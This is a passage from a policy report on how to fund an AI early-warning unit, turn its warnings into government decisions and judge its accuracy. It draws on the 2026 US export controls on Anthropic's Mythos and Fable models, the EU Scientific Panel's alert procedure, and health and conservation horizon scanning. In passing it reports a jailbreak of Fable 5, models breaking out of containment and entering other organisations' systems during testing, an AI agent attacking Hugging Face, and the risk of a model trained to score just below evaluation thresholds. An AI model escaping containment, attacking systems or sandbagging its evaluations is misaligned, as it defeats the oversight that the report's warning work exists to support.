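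Fees can also influence what a public body does with its time. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines, and in return the agency has agreed to targets for finishing its reviews. The companies wanted faster approvals, and the original law let the agency spend the fees only on reviews. For ten years, reviews therefore had a growing source of money that could not be used for the early-warning work of watching for side effects once a drug was on sale. Congress let the fees pay for some of this monitoring in 2002 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2007.

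The drug law also lets the agency collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum level, which makes it harder to use the industry's money as an excuse to cut public money. However, the agency and the companies renegotiate the arrangement every five years, which gives the companies a regular chance to influence the agency's priorities.

An AI levy would cost each developer little. If five developers shared the £8.5 million equally, each would pay £1.7 million, or a little over $2 million. CNA reports that Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion, so its share would be about 0.02% of that. The small number of payers is a bigger problem, because if one of the five stopped offering its models in Britain, the unit would lose a fifth of its income unless the others made up the difference.

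The law should therefore fix the total the levy raises and divide it among companies by a formula, such as one based on their British revenue. It should state that the money is for early warning, and the companies should have no say in what the unit studies. A levy needs legislation, so it is too slow for a unit that has to start next year. It would fit naturally in the AI safety and security bill that British MPs have called for.

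### Credits and other help in kind

AI companies sometimes offer governments free use of their models instead of money. In the largest British example, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in help. According to the government's description of the lab, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will also help.

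These offers have benefits. The lab needs the best models to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, and companies can provide them faster than a government can buy them. Credits can also cover expensive experiments that a finance ministry might refuse to fund.

But the £200 million is probably worth less than it sounds. The companies may be valuing the credits at the prices they charge customers, which could be much higher than the cost of providing them. And because the lab can't pay salaries with credits, it might have too few scientists to use them all before they expire or the companies retire the models.

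Dependence is a more serious concern. The lab studies biological risks that advances in AI make possible, so it may one day find that an OpenAI or Anthropic model helped someone make a pathogen. Its managers would then have to criticise a company their other projects relied on. Even without any threat from the company, staff would know that it could offer a less generous renewal, and they might word their findings more gently without quite meaning to.

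Personal connections could add to the pressure. Anthropic's Matt Clifford, who publicly welcomed the lab, was the prime minister's AI adviser until June 2025 (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). This is a good reason to publish the terms of the deal, though it doesn't show that Clifford influenced them.

If the lab refused the credits, it would still depend on the same companies, because it would have to buy access to much the same models from them. AISI already depends on developers for access to unreleased models, whoever pays. But a government can make sure that no single company can stop the work. The lab will be a non-profit with public and philanthropic funding, which should help if the philanthropic money doesn't come from people with large stakes in AI companies.

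Before accepting credits from an AI company, a government should get a written agreement that states how long the credits last, bars the company from withdrawing them because of a finding, and gives it no right to approve publications. The lab should also be able to run its essential work on another company's model, or on an open-weight model on publicly owned computers, and should test this once a year.

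An early-warning unit should be stricter about what it accepts from the companies it watches. It can accept the access it needs for tests, but the government should pay for its staff, basic computing and all its scanning. Otherwise a company could weaken the unit by ending a discount.

### Sharing the cost between countries

It makes sense for countries to share the cost of early warning, because a warning about a dangerous model is useful to all of them. In the earlier illustrative example, a unit costing £10 million a year was worth far more than that to the world but only about £6 million to Britain. If countries divided the cost in proportion to their economic output, Britain would pay about £300,000 for the same £6 million benefit. But each country would have a reason not to contribute, because it would get most of the benefit even if it paid nothing.

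The International AI Safety Report shows that countries can share expertise fairly easily, though it pools much less money. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and around 30 countries have nominated members of its advisory panel. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat, so if Britain closed the secretariat, the other countries would need to find a new host. The report mainly summarises existing research, so it can help governments agree on what is known but can't replace tests of new models.

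Finland and Norway have proposed a body to monitor AI. Regular measurement would cost more than writing a report, and the body would need permanent staff, computing power and access to models. If it relied on donations, its budget could fall whenever a large donor lost interest.

Even compulsory dues don't fully solve this. The World Health Organization, whose many tasks include watching for disease outbreaks, charges its members dues but also relies heavily on voluntary contributions. The US, long its largest funder, left in January 2026, and the organisation reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

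An international monitoring body's funding would be more secure if members paid three years in advance and no country provided more than, say, 20% of the total. Small countries would gain the most from such a body, since few of them can afford a full testing team. Britain would still need its own staff to scan for risks, because an international body can't read British complaints and may take weeks to agree on the wording of a warning.

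### Combining the methods

No single funding method provides steady money, independence and a quick start. A British government could begin with a ring-fenced settlement for a minimum scanning team and a separate reserve for incidents, because the Treasury can set up both without a new law. If Parliament later passes an AI bill, a levy could pay for the team to grow. A set-aside makes more sense where reactive spending is rising fast and an independent auditor can check how spending is labelled. Pooled funding and company credits can help, but the team should be able to keep scanning without them.

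| Method | Stability | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year settlement | Good until it ends, but a new government can reopen it | Moderate, because ministers control the budget | Fast if the Treasury adds money between reviews |
| Yearly appropriation | Weak, because the legislature has to act every year | Moderate, with protection from ministers only if the law names the team | Fast after a crisis, slow when a budget is late |
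| Crisis reserve | Good for early-warning money that already exists, but adds none | No direct effect | Fast once the rules exist |
| Set-aside | Good in law, but open to relabelling and delay | Moderate, because officials define what counts | Slow to create, then automatic |
| Industry levy | Good if a law fixes the total | Weak if companies negotiate the terms or a minister controls the budget | Slow, because it needs legislation |
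| Company credits | Weak, because a company can end or change the offer | Weak when the unit also watches the donor | Fast |
| Pooled funding | Moderate with advance dues, weak with voluntary gifts | Good against any one company or minister, weaker against a dominant donor | Slow |

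## Turning a warning into a decision

Money and protected staff can produce a good warning, but somebody still has to act on it. In the illustrative example of attacks on banks, an early-warning unit prevented £15 million of losses a year, assuming ministers responded to 40% of its correct warnings. If they responded to 80%, the same staff would prevent £30 million. Improving the response could easily be cheaper than doubling the scanning.

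### Why a correct warning can change nothing

Sometimes no part of government is clearly responsible for a risk. A government analyst who wrote a note about face-swapping software in January 2018 could have sent it to the police, the culture ministry or the data protection regulator. Each could reasonably have thought it was a matter for one of the others.

A body may also be responsible for a problem but lack the legal power to act on it. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the European Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

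People can agree that a risk is growing without agreeing on when to act. Mengesha and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, in which disputes over where a dangerous threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action. AI companies publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these differ a lot, and outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one.

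Finally, acting early has immediate drawbacks, while the benefit comes later, if at all. A minister who delays a popular model will get complaints from its users the same day. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented one or the danger was never real.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

On paper, pandemic influenza had none of these problems. It was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the health department was in charge of planning for it. But the government's 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so the plans were mostly about treating the sick and keeping services running. People without symptoms could spread Covid-19, and at first there was no vaccine, so Britain needed mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine rules, most of which it had to develop during the outbreak.

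Mengesha and colleagues say the mismatch made the response ineffective. That slightly overstates the problem, since the stockpile of protective equipment for flu was of some use. But the public inquiry into the pandemic also concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Health officials had a better warning in 2016, when they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. The main plan stayed much the same. Some work on pandemic readiness then stopped when officials had to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

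The register correctly rated a pandemic as likely, but ranking it as the top risk did not show what capabilities the government would need. A later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. An AI unit could repeat the mistake of planning too narrowly if it prepared only for another agent like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

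In June 2026 the US government acted quickly on a warning about two Anthropic AI models built on the same technology. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for specialised uses. A researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way past its safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed this on to the administration.

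On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those in the US. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The department used export controls, which governments designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. These controls are awkward to apply to a model that stays on American computers and answers questions from anywhere.

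Nobody had agreed beforehand what would justify such an order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also complained that the company had released Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse that could have approved it. But the government had not yet set it up, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed a letter against the controls, arguing that several other models could find security flaws just as well.

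CAISI should have been able to help settle that argument. Transformer reports that the centre's head, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's capabilities, and that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle between people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders.

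On 26 June the department let selected American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, after reviewing the security concerns, it lifted the remaining controls (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic promised to look harder for security risks and to report malicious use to the government. The department kept the right to bring the controls back, according to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, which also cites a source who said Anthropic had already fixed the vulnerabilities regulators had found.

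That last detail means technical evidence could have mattered. If CAISSI found those vulnerabilities, or contributed to the department's review, it may have had more influence on ending the restrictions than on starting them. These later reports don't contradict Transformer's account of how the restrictions began. But Hoefer warned at the time that almost everything known about the case was second-hand, much of it from people with an interest in how others saw it, and the order itself was not public.

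It is therefore hard to say whether the warning was right. If other models could do the same things, the order prevented little and took a useful tool away from defenders for up to 18 days. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, the order may have prevented attacks, although users could already have copied the technique to other models. A published threshold would have made clear which facts mattered, though it would not have settled them.

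Britain had responded more cautiously to an earlier version of Mythos in April. After AISI published its test results, the government wrote to business leaders about the danger, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. A letter can't make a company repair its network, but it costs little to send and does little harm if the warning turns out to be wrong.

### The EU's route from warning to action

The EU has written down more of the process. The European Commission appoints the 60 independent experts on its Scientific Panel for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio is a member.

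The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 90* page gives in full. The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

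The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members of the panel draft an alert, on their own initiative if they wish. It has to name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the reasons for concern.
2. More than half of the members must support it, which means at least 31 if the panel is full.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure system.
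4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
5. The office either decides to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or closes the alert. Before using them, it has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
6. If the office goes ahead, three members of the panel advise on the measures.

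Articles 91 to 93 cover the powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and order that it be changed or withdrawn. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The AI Office has to make a decision about an alert from the panel, but it doesn't have to do anything about the risk, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to get information from a developer, with the support of a third of its members, and the AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. The office doesn't have to give reasons when it closes an alert, even though an alert is more serious and needs more votes. The Commission could fix this by promising to send written reasons to the panel and the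 board.

The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts yet. The Commission's reports on the two most relevant recent meetings, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mention none. An alert could still have been issued confidentially, because the regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish does not mention alerts. The panel is also very new. Its members did not meet in person until 23 November, when they were still deciding what to study first.

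It has already had some influence less formally. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping human control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed. Because the office was already investigating, an alert about those incidents would have added little besides a deadline.

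An alert would be more useful for a danger that the office had overlooked or preferred not to pursue. Getting 31 experts to agree protects developers from an alert based on one member's pet theory, but it could take weeks. The panel could shorten the process by adopting an emergency voting procedure with a deadline of, say, three days.

Even after a prompt alert, the law might limit what regulators can do. Both companies' models got into other organisations' systems during testing, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises a broader reading, under which the Act covers the whole life of a model that its developer plans to offer in the EU. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could do little about a dangerous model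 before its release, even if the panel correctly identified it during training. The current investigations may settle this question. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the EU to follow up its requests with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### Deciding in advance

A trigger is an observation agreed in advance that obliges a named body to act. This lets people debate when to act before a particular company, product or minister is involved. Several AI developers have adopted a voluntary version, known as if-then commitments, in which the company takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Commercial pressure can weaken these commitments. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's latest safety policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

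How sure a government needs to be before it acts should depend on what it plans to do. Suppose that an action costs C and would avoid losses of A if the warning is right. The action is worth taking when the probability that the warning is right, p, satisfies

p > C / A

These figures are illustrative:

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided if the warning is right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
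| Warn hospitals and banks | £1m | £100m | 1% |
| Check and repair their weakest networks | £20m | £200m | 10% |
| Delay a model's release by a month | £150m | £500m | 30% |

Each of the three steps needs its own threshold, because one low enough for the letter would be too low for the delay. A government that waits until it is 30% sure before doing anything loses the benefit of the cheaper steps. The US order of June was closest to the most expensive step, and nobody has published an estimate of how sure officials were. The formula leaves out the credibility a unit loses with each false alarm, so the real thresholds should be somewhat higher, especially for public warnings.

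Waiting for certainty can also make action impossible. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates five of them, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. Another of the 15 is progress in training methods. The paper cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need about 1,100 at the slowest rate and about three at the fastest. Regulators can find a building that holds 1,100 chips, but three would fit in a spare room, where regulators could not find them.

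The fastest estimate may well be wrong, and the ratings are one author's judgement. But the argument is good enough to justify setting triggers earlier than feels necessary, at least for steps that keep options open, such as tracking where AI chips are.

Triggers have drawbacks. Officials may set them so high that they never fire, or quietly move them when they are about to fire. A developer can train a model to score just below a test's threshold. Triggers also can't be written for dangers that nobody has thought of.

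### Planning around what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues propose another approach, capability-based planning, which starts from what a government would need to be able to do in many possible crises rather than from a prediction of which one will happen. American and British emergency planners already work this way for other threats.

The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether a human approved the decisive step, then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. This is meant to stop planners from filling the library with whatever worries them most. Of the 15 scenarios the US once used for national planning, 12 were about terrorism, which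 skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

Each capability combines an action with a target. For example, combining "contain" with "deployment" means cutting off a model that is already running. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer yes or no to whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

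A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities by counting the share of scenarios in which a capability passes. The pilot used five:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
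| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself. It ranked highly under most rules but not under "decisive only", where mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios. Under that rule, containing a deployed model counted in 32%, more than anything else.

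If the result holds up, a government could start working on coordination without first agreeing on which AI risk is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two cheap steps, naming a lead body for each type of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government with most of them might still fail.

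The pilot is too small to establish much of this. The research team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Any of the other 52 might rank above coordination, and two ratings can't show whether experts in general would agree. The full exercise would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, making 1,820 pairings that each need up to five judgements from every rater.

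The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five require a capability to help "at least partly", which favours capabilities that help a little in many situations. The one rule with a higher bar for effectiveness produced a different result. A fairer test would include a greater variety of rules.

The method also cannot show how well prepared a particular country is or when it should act. Mengesha and colleagues say that it does not specify triggers for action. A government needs both preparation and triggers, because a trigger is useless if nobody has the means to respond, and even a well-prepared team may wait too long without one. In Britain, the obvious place to plan for AI crises is the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 types of emergency response in 2026. But no organisation is yet responsible for working out which types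 of response AI crises would add to that list.

### One trigger in full

The example below concerns the moment when anyone can download a model that can break into a well-protected network. OpenAI's newest models have already broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, but OpenAI can restrict who uses them. The numbers and deadlines in the example are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
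|---|---|
| Observation | An open-weight model breaks into Zero Energy, with the known router mistake corrected, in at least 3 of 10 runs. |
| Confidence needed | A second team, at the NCSC or CAISSI, gets at least 3 successes in 10 new runs and finds no sign that the model had seen the solution. |
| Owner | The chief executive of the NCSC, or a named deputy. |
| Deadline | AISI reports its result within 24 hours. The second team finishes within five days. The owner acts within 24 hours of confirmation. |
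| Action | Send hospitals, banks, and power and water companies a list of urgent repairs. Have the vulnerability centre check the weakest networks first. Brief the Cabinet committee on AI. |
| Standing down | Stop when checks show that 95% of these organisations have made the repairs, or after 90 days unless the owner gives written reasons to continue. If the second team does not confirm the result, cancel at once and record a false alarm. |

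Requiring two sets of runs filters out lucky results without missing many real ones. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds in half its runs will pass both sets about 89% of the time. One that succeeds in 5% of runs will pass both about once in 7,600 attempts.

The action is purely defensive because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For the same reason, this trigger gives defenders very little time to prepare, so an earlier trigger should come before it. As soon as any closed model breaks into the network, the NCSC should have a month to list the repairs and find out who would receive the list. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so that should leave time to fix the worst problems.

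The owner should be able to decide against acting, since the person who wrote the trigger could not foresee everything. But an owner who does so should have to explain why, in writing and within a week, to the Cabinet committee and to the parliamentary committee that oversees AI policy. Without that duty, the owner could easily ignore the trigger.

Horizon scanners will mostly find things that no trigger covers. The government could require a named official to answer each note they send about these within ten working days, by agreeing to act, to measure something specific, or to drop the matter and say why. The scanners might have to limit themselves to two notes a month to keep this manageable. Under this rule, an official would have had to answer a note about face-swapping software sent in late January 2018 by mid-February, and sign the answer even if it was to drop the matter.

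## Testing whether the early warning works

An official who has to answer two notes a month will soon want to know how often the scanners are right. The scanners also need to know how much they miss, because a team that flags only obvious dangers can be right nearly every time and still be of little use.

### Four measures

- Flag accuracy is the share of flagged signals that became real.
- The catch rate is the share of real risks that the unit flagged beforehand.
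- Lead time shows whether a warning came early enough for anyone to use it.
- Decisions changed are the cases in which a warning led somebody to do something they would not otherwise have done.

Suppose a unit flags 40 signals over five years. Eight become real risks, and four other real risks appear that the unit never flagged. Its flag accuracy is 8/40, or 20%, and its catch rate is 8/12, or 67%.

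That catch rate may overstate the unit's usefulness, because some of the eight warnings could have come too late. If the lead times were 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 30 months, the average is 7.4 months, but the 30-month warning raises it, and the median is only four. If defenders need four months to respond, four warnings came in time. If ministers acted on three of those, warnings changed a decision on 3 of the 12 real risks, or 25%.

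Luck also has a large effect on numbers this small. A unit that catches 8 of 12 risks could have a long-run catch rate from about 39% to 86% (a 95% range), so a fall from 67% to 50% over the next five years would give a funder little reason to think the unit had got worse.

Flag accuracy is easy to manipulate, since a flag with no deadline never counts as wrong. With each flag, the unit should therefore record what would count as the risk becoming real, and by when. The unit shouldn't measure its own catch rate, because scanners are poor judges of what they missed. Each year someone outside the unit, such as a university team, could list the ten most serious new AI harms from incident reports, complaints and the press. They should check whether and when the unit flagged each one only after finishing the list.

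### How many false alarms are too many

A flag accuracy of 20% can be acceptable if wrong flags take little time to investigate. Suppose each one takes ten working days. The 32 wrong flags then take 320 days, or about a year and a half of one person's time, spread over five years. If the unit had flagged only its 15 strongest signals and five had become real, its flag accuracy would have risen to 33%, and it would have spent 220 fewer days on wrong flags, about one working year. But it would have missed three more real risks, lowering its catch rate to 42%. The time saved would be worth that only if those three risks were trivial.

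False alarms do much more harm when people are expected to act on a warning, because they may ignore the next one. Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the US with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. A local rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They also found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms.

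Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern US. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Most people overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

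Deaths are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers are, though areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. Neither study shows how a minister would react. Ministers probably lose patience sooner than the public does, because a minister who gets every warning from the same small team can easily count the false alarms, while a household that hears a siren doesn't know the local error rate.

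The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) suggests that openness can reduce this scepticism. An AI unit could print its record at the top of every note, with separate figures for requests to look at something and warnings that call for action. An accuracy of 20% is fine for requests to look, but it would be disastrous for warnings that lead officials to close a payment system.

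### Records from conservation and health

Conservation scientists have tried to check the accuracy of their own early warnings. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how the 15 topics from their first global horizon scan, in 2009, had developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. This means 73% of the warnings were accurate if moderate effects count, and 33% if they don't.

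These figures probably overstate how well the scan did. Some of the people judging the scan had helped to run it, and a topic such as synthetic meat can get a lot of press coverage without having much effect on wildlife. The review also did not count important issues that the scan had missed, so it cannot show what share of the important issues the scan caught. Twelve conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them, but they might have done so without the scan.

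The review also doesn't show whether the panel chose well. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes the method, which was the same as in earlier years. Experts suggested 81 issues, and 20 participants scored each one from 1 to 1,000, giving high scores to issues that were little known and likely to matter. They then kept a few dozen for further discussion. If the rejected issues became important as often as the chosen ones, the scoring added nothing. An AI unit can test this in its own work with almost no extra effort by keeping a list of the signals it rejects.

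Health services scan for new drugs and devices so they can plan before doctors start asking for them. Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre had a flag accuracy of 14%, judged by experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later. Its catch rate was 71%, so its record was close to that of the invented unit above. The 95% range for the catch rate is 36% to 92%, which implies that only about seven of the technologies turned out to be important.

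When the centre dismissed a technology, it was right 98% of the time. The other figures imply that about 94% of the technologies were unimportant, so someone who dismissed every one without reading about it would still have been right about 94% of the time.

*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 non-drug technologies that a Spanish horizon-scanning service identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the service's three main sources, 31% of the technologies later received a full official assessment, and the service had spotted them three years earlier. That is a useful lead time, but an assessment shows only that officials took an interest, and the service's own flag may have prompted that interest.

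Inside information doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, checked the licensing dates that drug companies had predicted to an English scanning centre. Only 26 of 108 predictions (24%) were right to within a month. Of the predictions made more than two years ahead, 20% were right, compared with 27% of those made nearer the time. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the accuracy of these shorter-range predictions as almost two-thirds, which is actually the share of all accurate predictions that were short-range.

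The companies' real record was worse than 24%, because the study included only drugs that were eventually licensed. An AI unit that plans its tests around developers' expected release dates should leave plenty of slack in its schedule.

These services can't be ranked by their percentages because each study used a different test for whether a topic was real. A topic counted in the conservation study if it had spread through journals and the news, in the British health study if experts thought it had mattered, and in the Spanish study if officials had assessed it. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field still has no standard rules for reporting how scanners find, select and rank what they flag. The studies suggest that a competent service can have a flag accuracy well below 50% and still catch most of what matters, though the evidence on the catch rate comes from about seven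 cases.

### Marking a British forecast from 2023

Some government forecasts about AI have now passed their deadlines. The UK government published a three-part report around the AI safety summit of November 2023. The fairest part to test is *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, because it has a deadline, draws partly on intelligence assessments and defines its probability words. "Unlikely", for example, means a chance of 25–35%. The main part, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper and does not set out official policy. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* contains five scenarios for 2030, which it says are not predictions.

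The table includes every sentence that combines a plain term from this scale with a deadline of the end of 2025. Comparisons such as "more likely" don't count. Five sentences qualify. A statement is right if the event happened by the deadline and the government had put its chance above 50%, or if it didn't happen and the government had put its chance below 50%.

| Event | Chance given | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
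|---|---|---|---|
| AI development slows down by 2025 | 25–35% | AISI's tests showed rapid progress through 2025, and faster progress in 2026 | Right |
| Developers release better and larger language models, though it is "unclear" how far this will improve practical uses by 2025 | 95–100% for the release | Better models came out, but the half of the sentence with a deadline makes no prediction | Too vague |
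| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | 10–20% | Open-weight models were 6–10 months behind at hacking for most of 2025, and were still behind in late 2026 | Right |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | 25–35% | Models still failed about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in late 2025. A year later, two broke into its hardest network | Right, but soon out of date |
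| Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology, by 2025 | 40–50% | Nobody knows how fast these would have developed without it, and "some" could mean any two of them | Too vague |

Three right, two too vague and none wrong looks like a good result. But all three correct statements said, in effect, that things would carry on as they were. To see how much skill that took, one can use the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

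B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If we take the middle of each range (30%, 15% and 30%), the government scores about 0.07 on the three statements. Someone who gave each event a 5% chance because big changes are rare would have scored 0.0025.

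That complacent forecaster would have done badly a year later. If both had repeated their hacking forecasts for 2026, and a judge had counted the break-in to AISI's network as full automation, the government would have scored 0.49 on that forecast and the complacent forecaster 0.90. Three forecasts are far too few to rank forecasters, and a unit would need dozens before its score meant much.

The five statements also don't show what the government missed. Annex B mentions AI-made sexual images of children twice but doesn't mention sexual images of adults, although the Reddit forum for them had appeared six years earlier. AI Forensics counted Grok's pictures from the last week of 2025, so this harm falls just inside the forecast's period. The omission is worse because the harm was hardly an emerging risk by then.

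Annex A did better on AI agents. In one of its scenarios, agents from open-source developers arrive in the late 2020s and seize other people's data and computing power to reach their goals. The model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, so the scenario would have been wrong about the date and the developer if read as a prediction. It was still an excellent lead, because it could have prompted officials to ask every developer how it contained its agents.

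Annex B also says that there will "almost certainly be unanticipated risks". This is true, but no event could prove it wrong, so it is of little use to anyone planning a budget. A more useful version would be something like "There is a 10% chance that by 31 December 2025 a model will break into this named test network without human help."

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

If a government acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. This may have lowered the measured accuracy of Britain's scanning for new health technology, because one purpose of its warnings is to help hospitals control how they adopt that technology. If hospitals restricted a device after a warning, the device would have had less impact, and experts would then have judged the warning wrong.

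Suppose six of the illustrative unit's 32 apparent false alarms were real threats that somebody stopped. Its flag accuracy would then be 35% (14/40) instead of 20%, and its catch rate would be 78% (14/18) instead of 67%. But if the unit could claim credit whenever a flagged threat didn't happen, none of its flags would ever count as false alarms.

People still argue about whether early warning worked in the case of the millennium bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. The world spent as much as $500 billion preparing, and very little went wrong. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. The main evidence is that countries which did much less had no serious trouble either. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it came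 through about as well as Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion.

An article from the time in Communications of the ACM argued instead that serious disruption could have followed without the last months of repairs. Both views could be partly right. Italy's experience is good evidence that checking lifts, vending machines and small firms' computers achieved little. It is much weaker evidence about banks and power stations, because Italy repaired its critical systems too, and Quiggin accepts that a few systems had to be repaired before they failed.

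Quiggin also complains that nobody seriously evaluated the spending afterwards. Australia's official account was a self-congratulatory 17 pages. The complaint seems too strong for the US, where Congress's auditors evaluated the spending retrospectively in 2000, according to the National Academies. However, Quiggin mainly wanted a comparison of costs and benefits. The point about incentives is harder to dispute. Anyone who advised against the repairs risked blame for a failure, while anyone who recommended them could always cite a quiet outcome as proof of being right. An AI unit's staff have the same incentive.

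Dated predictions make this excuse harder to use, especially if they include a sign that should appear before the main event. Consultants had estimated that 35% of millennium-bug failures would happen during 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so governments had a reason to cut back before January 2000. An AI unit that expects attacks on banks next year should likewise say what it expects to see by June, and lower its estimate if that doesn't happen.

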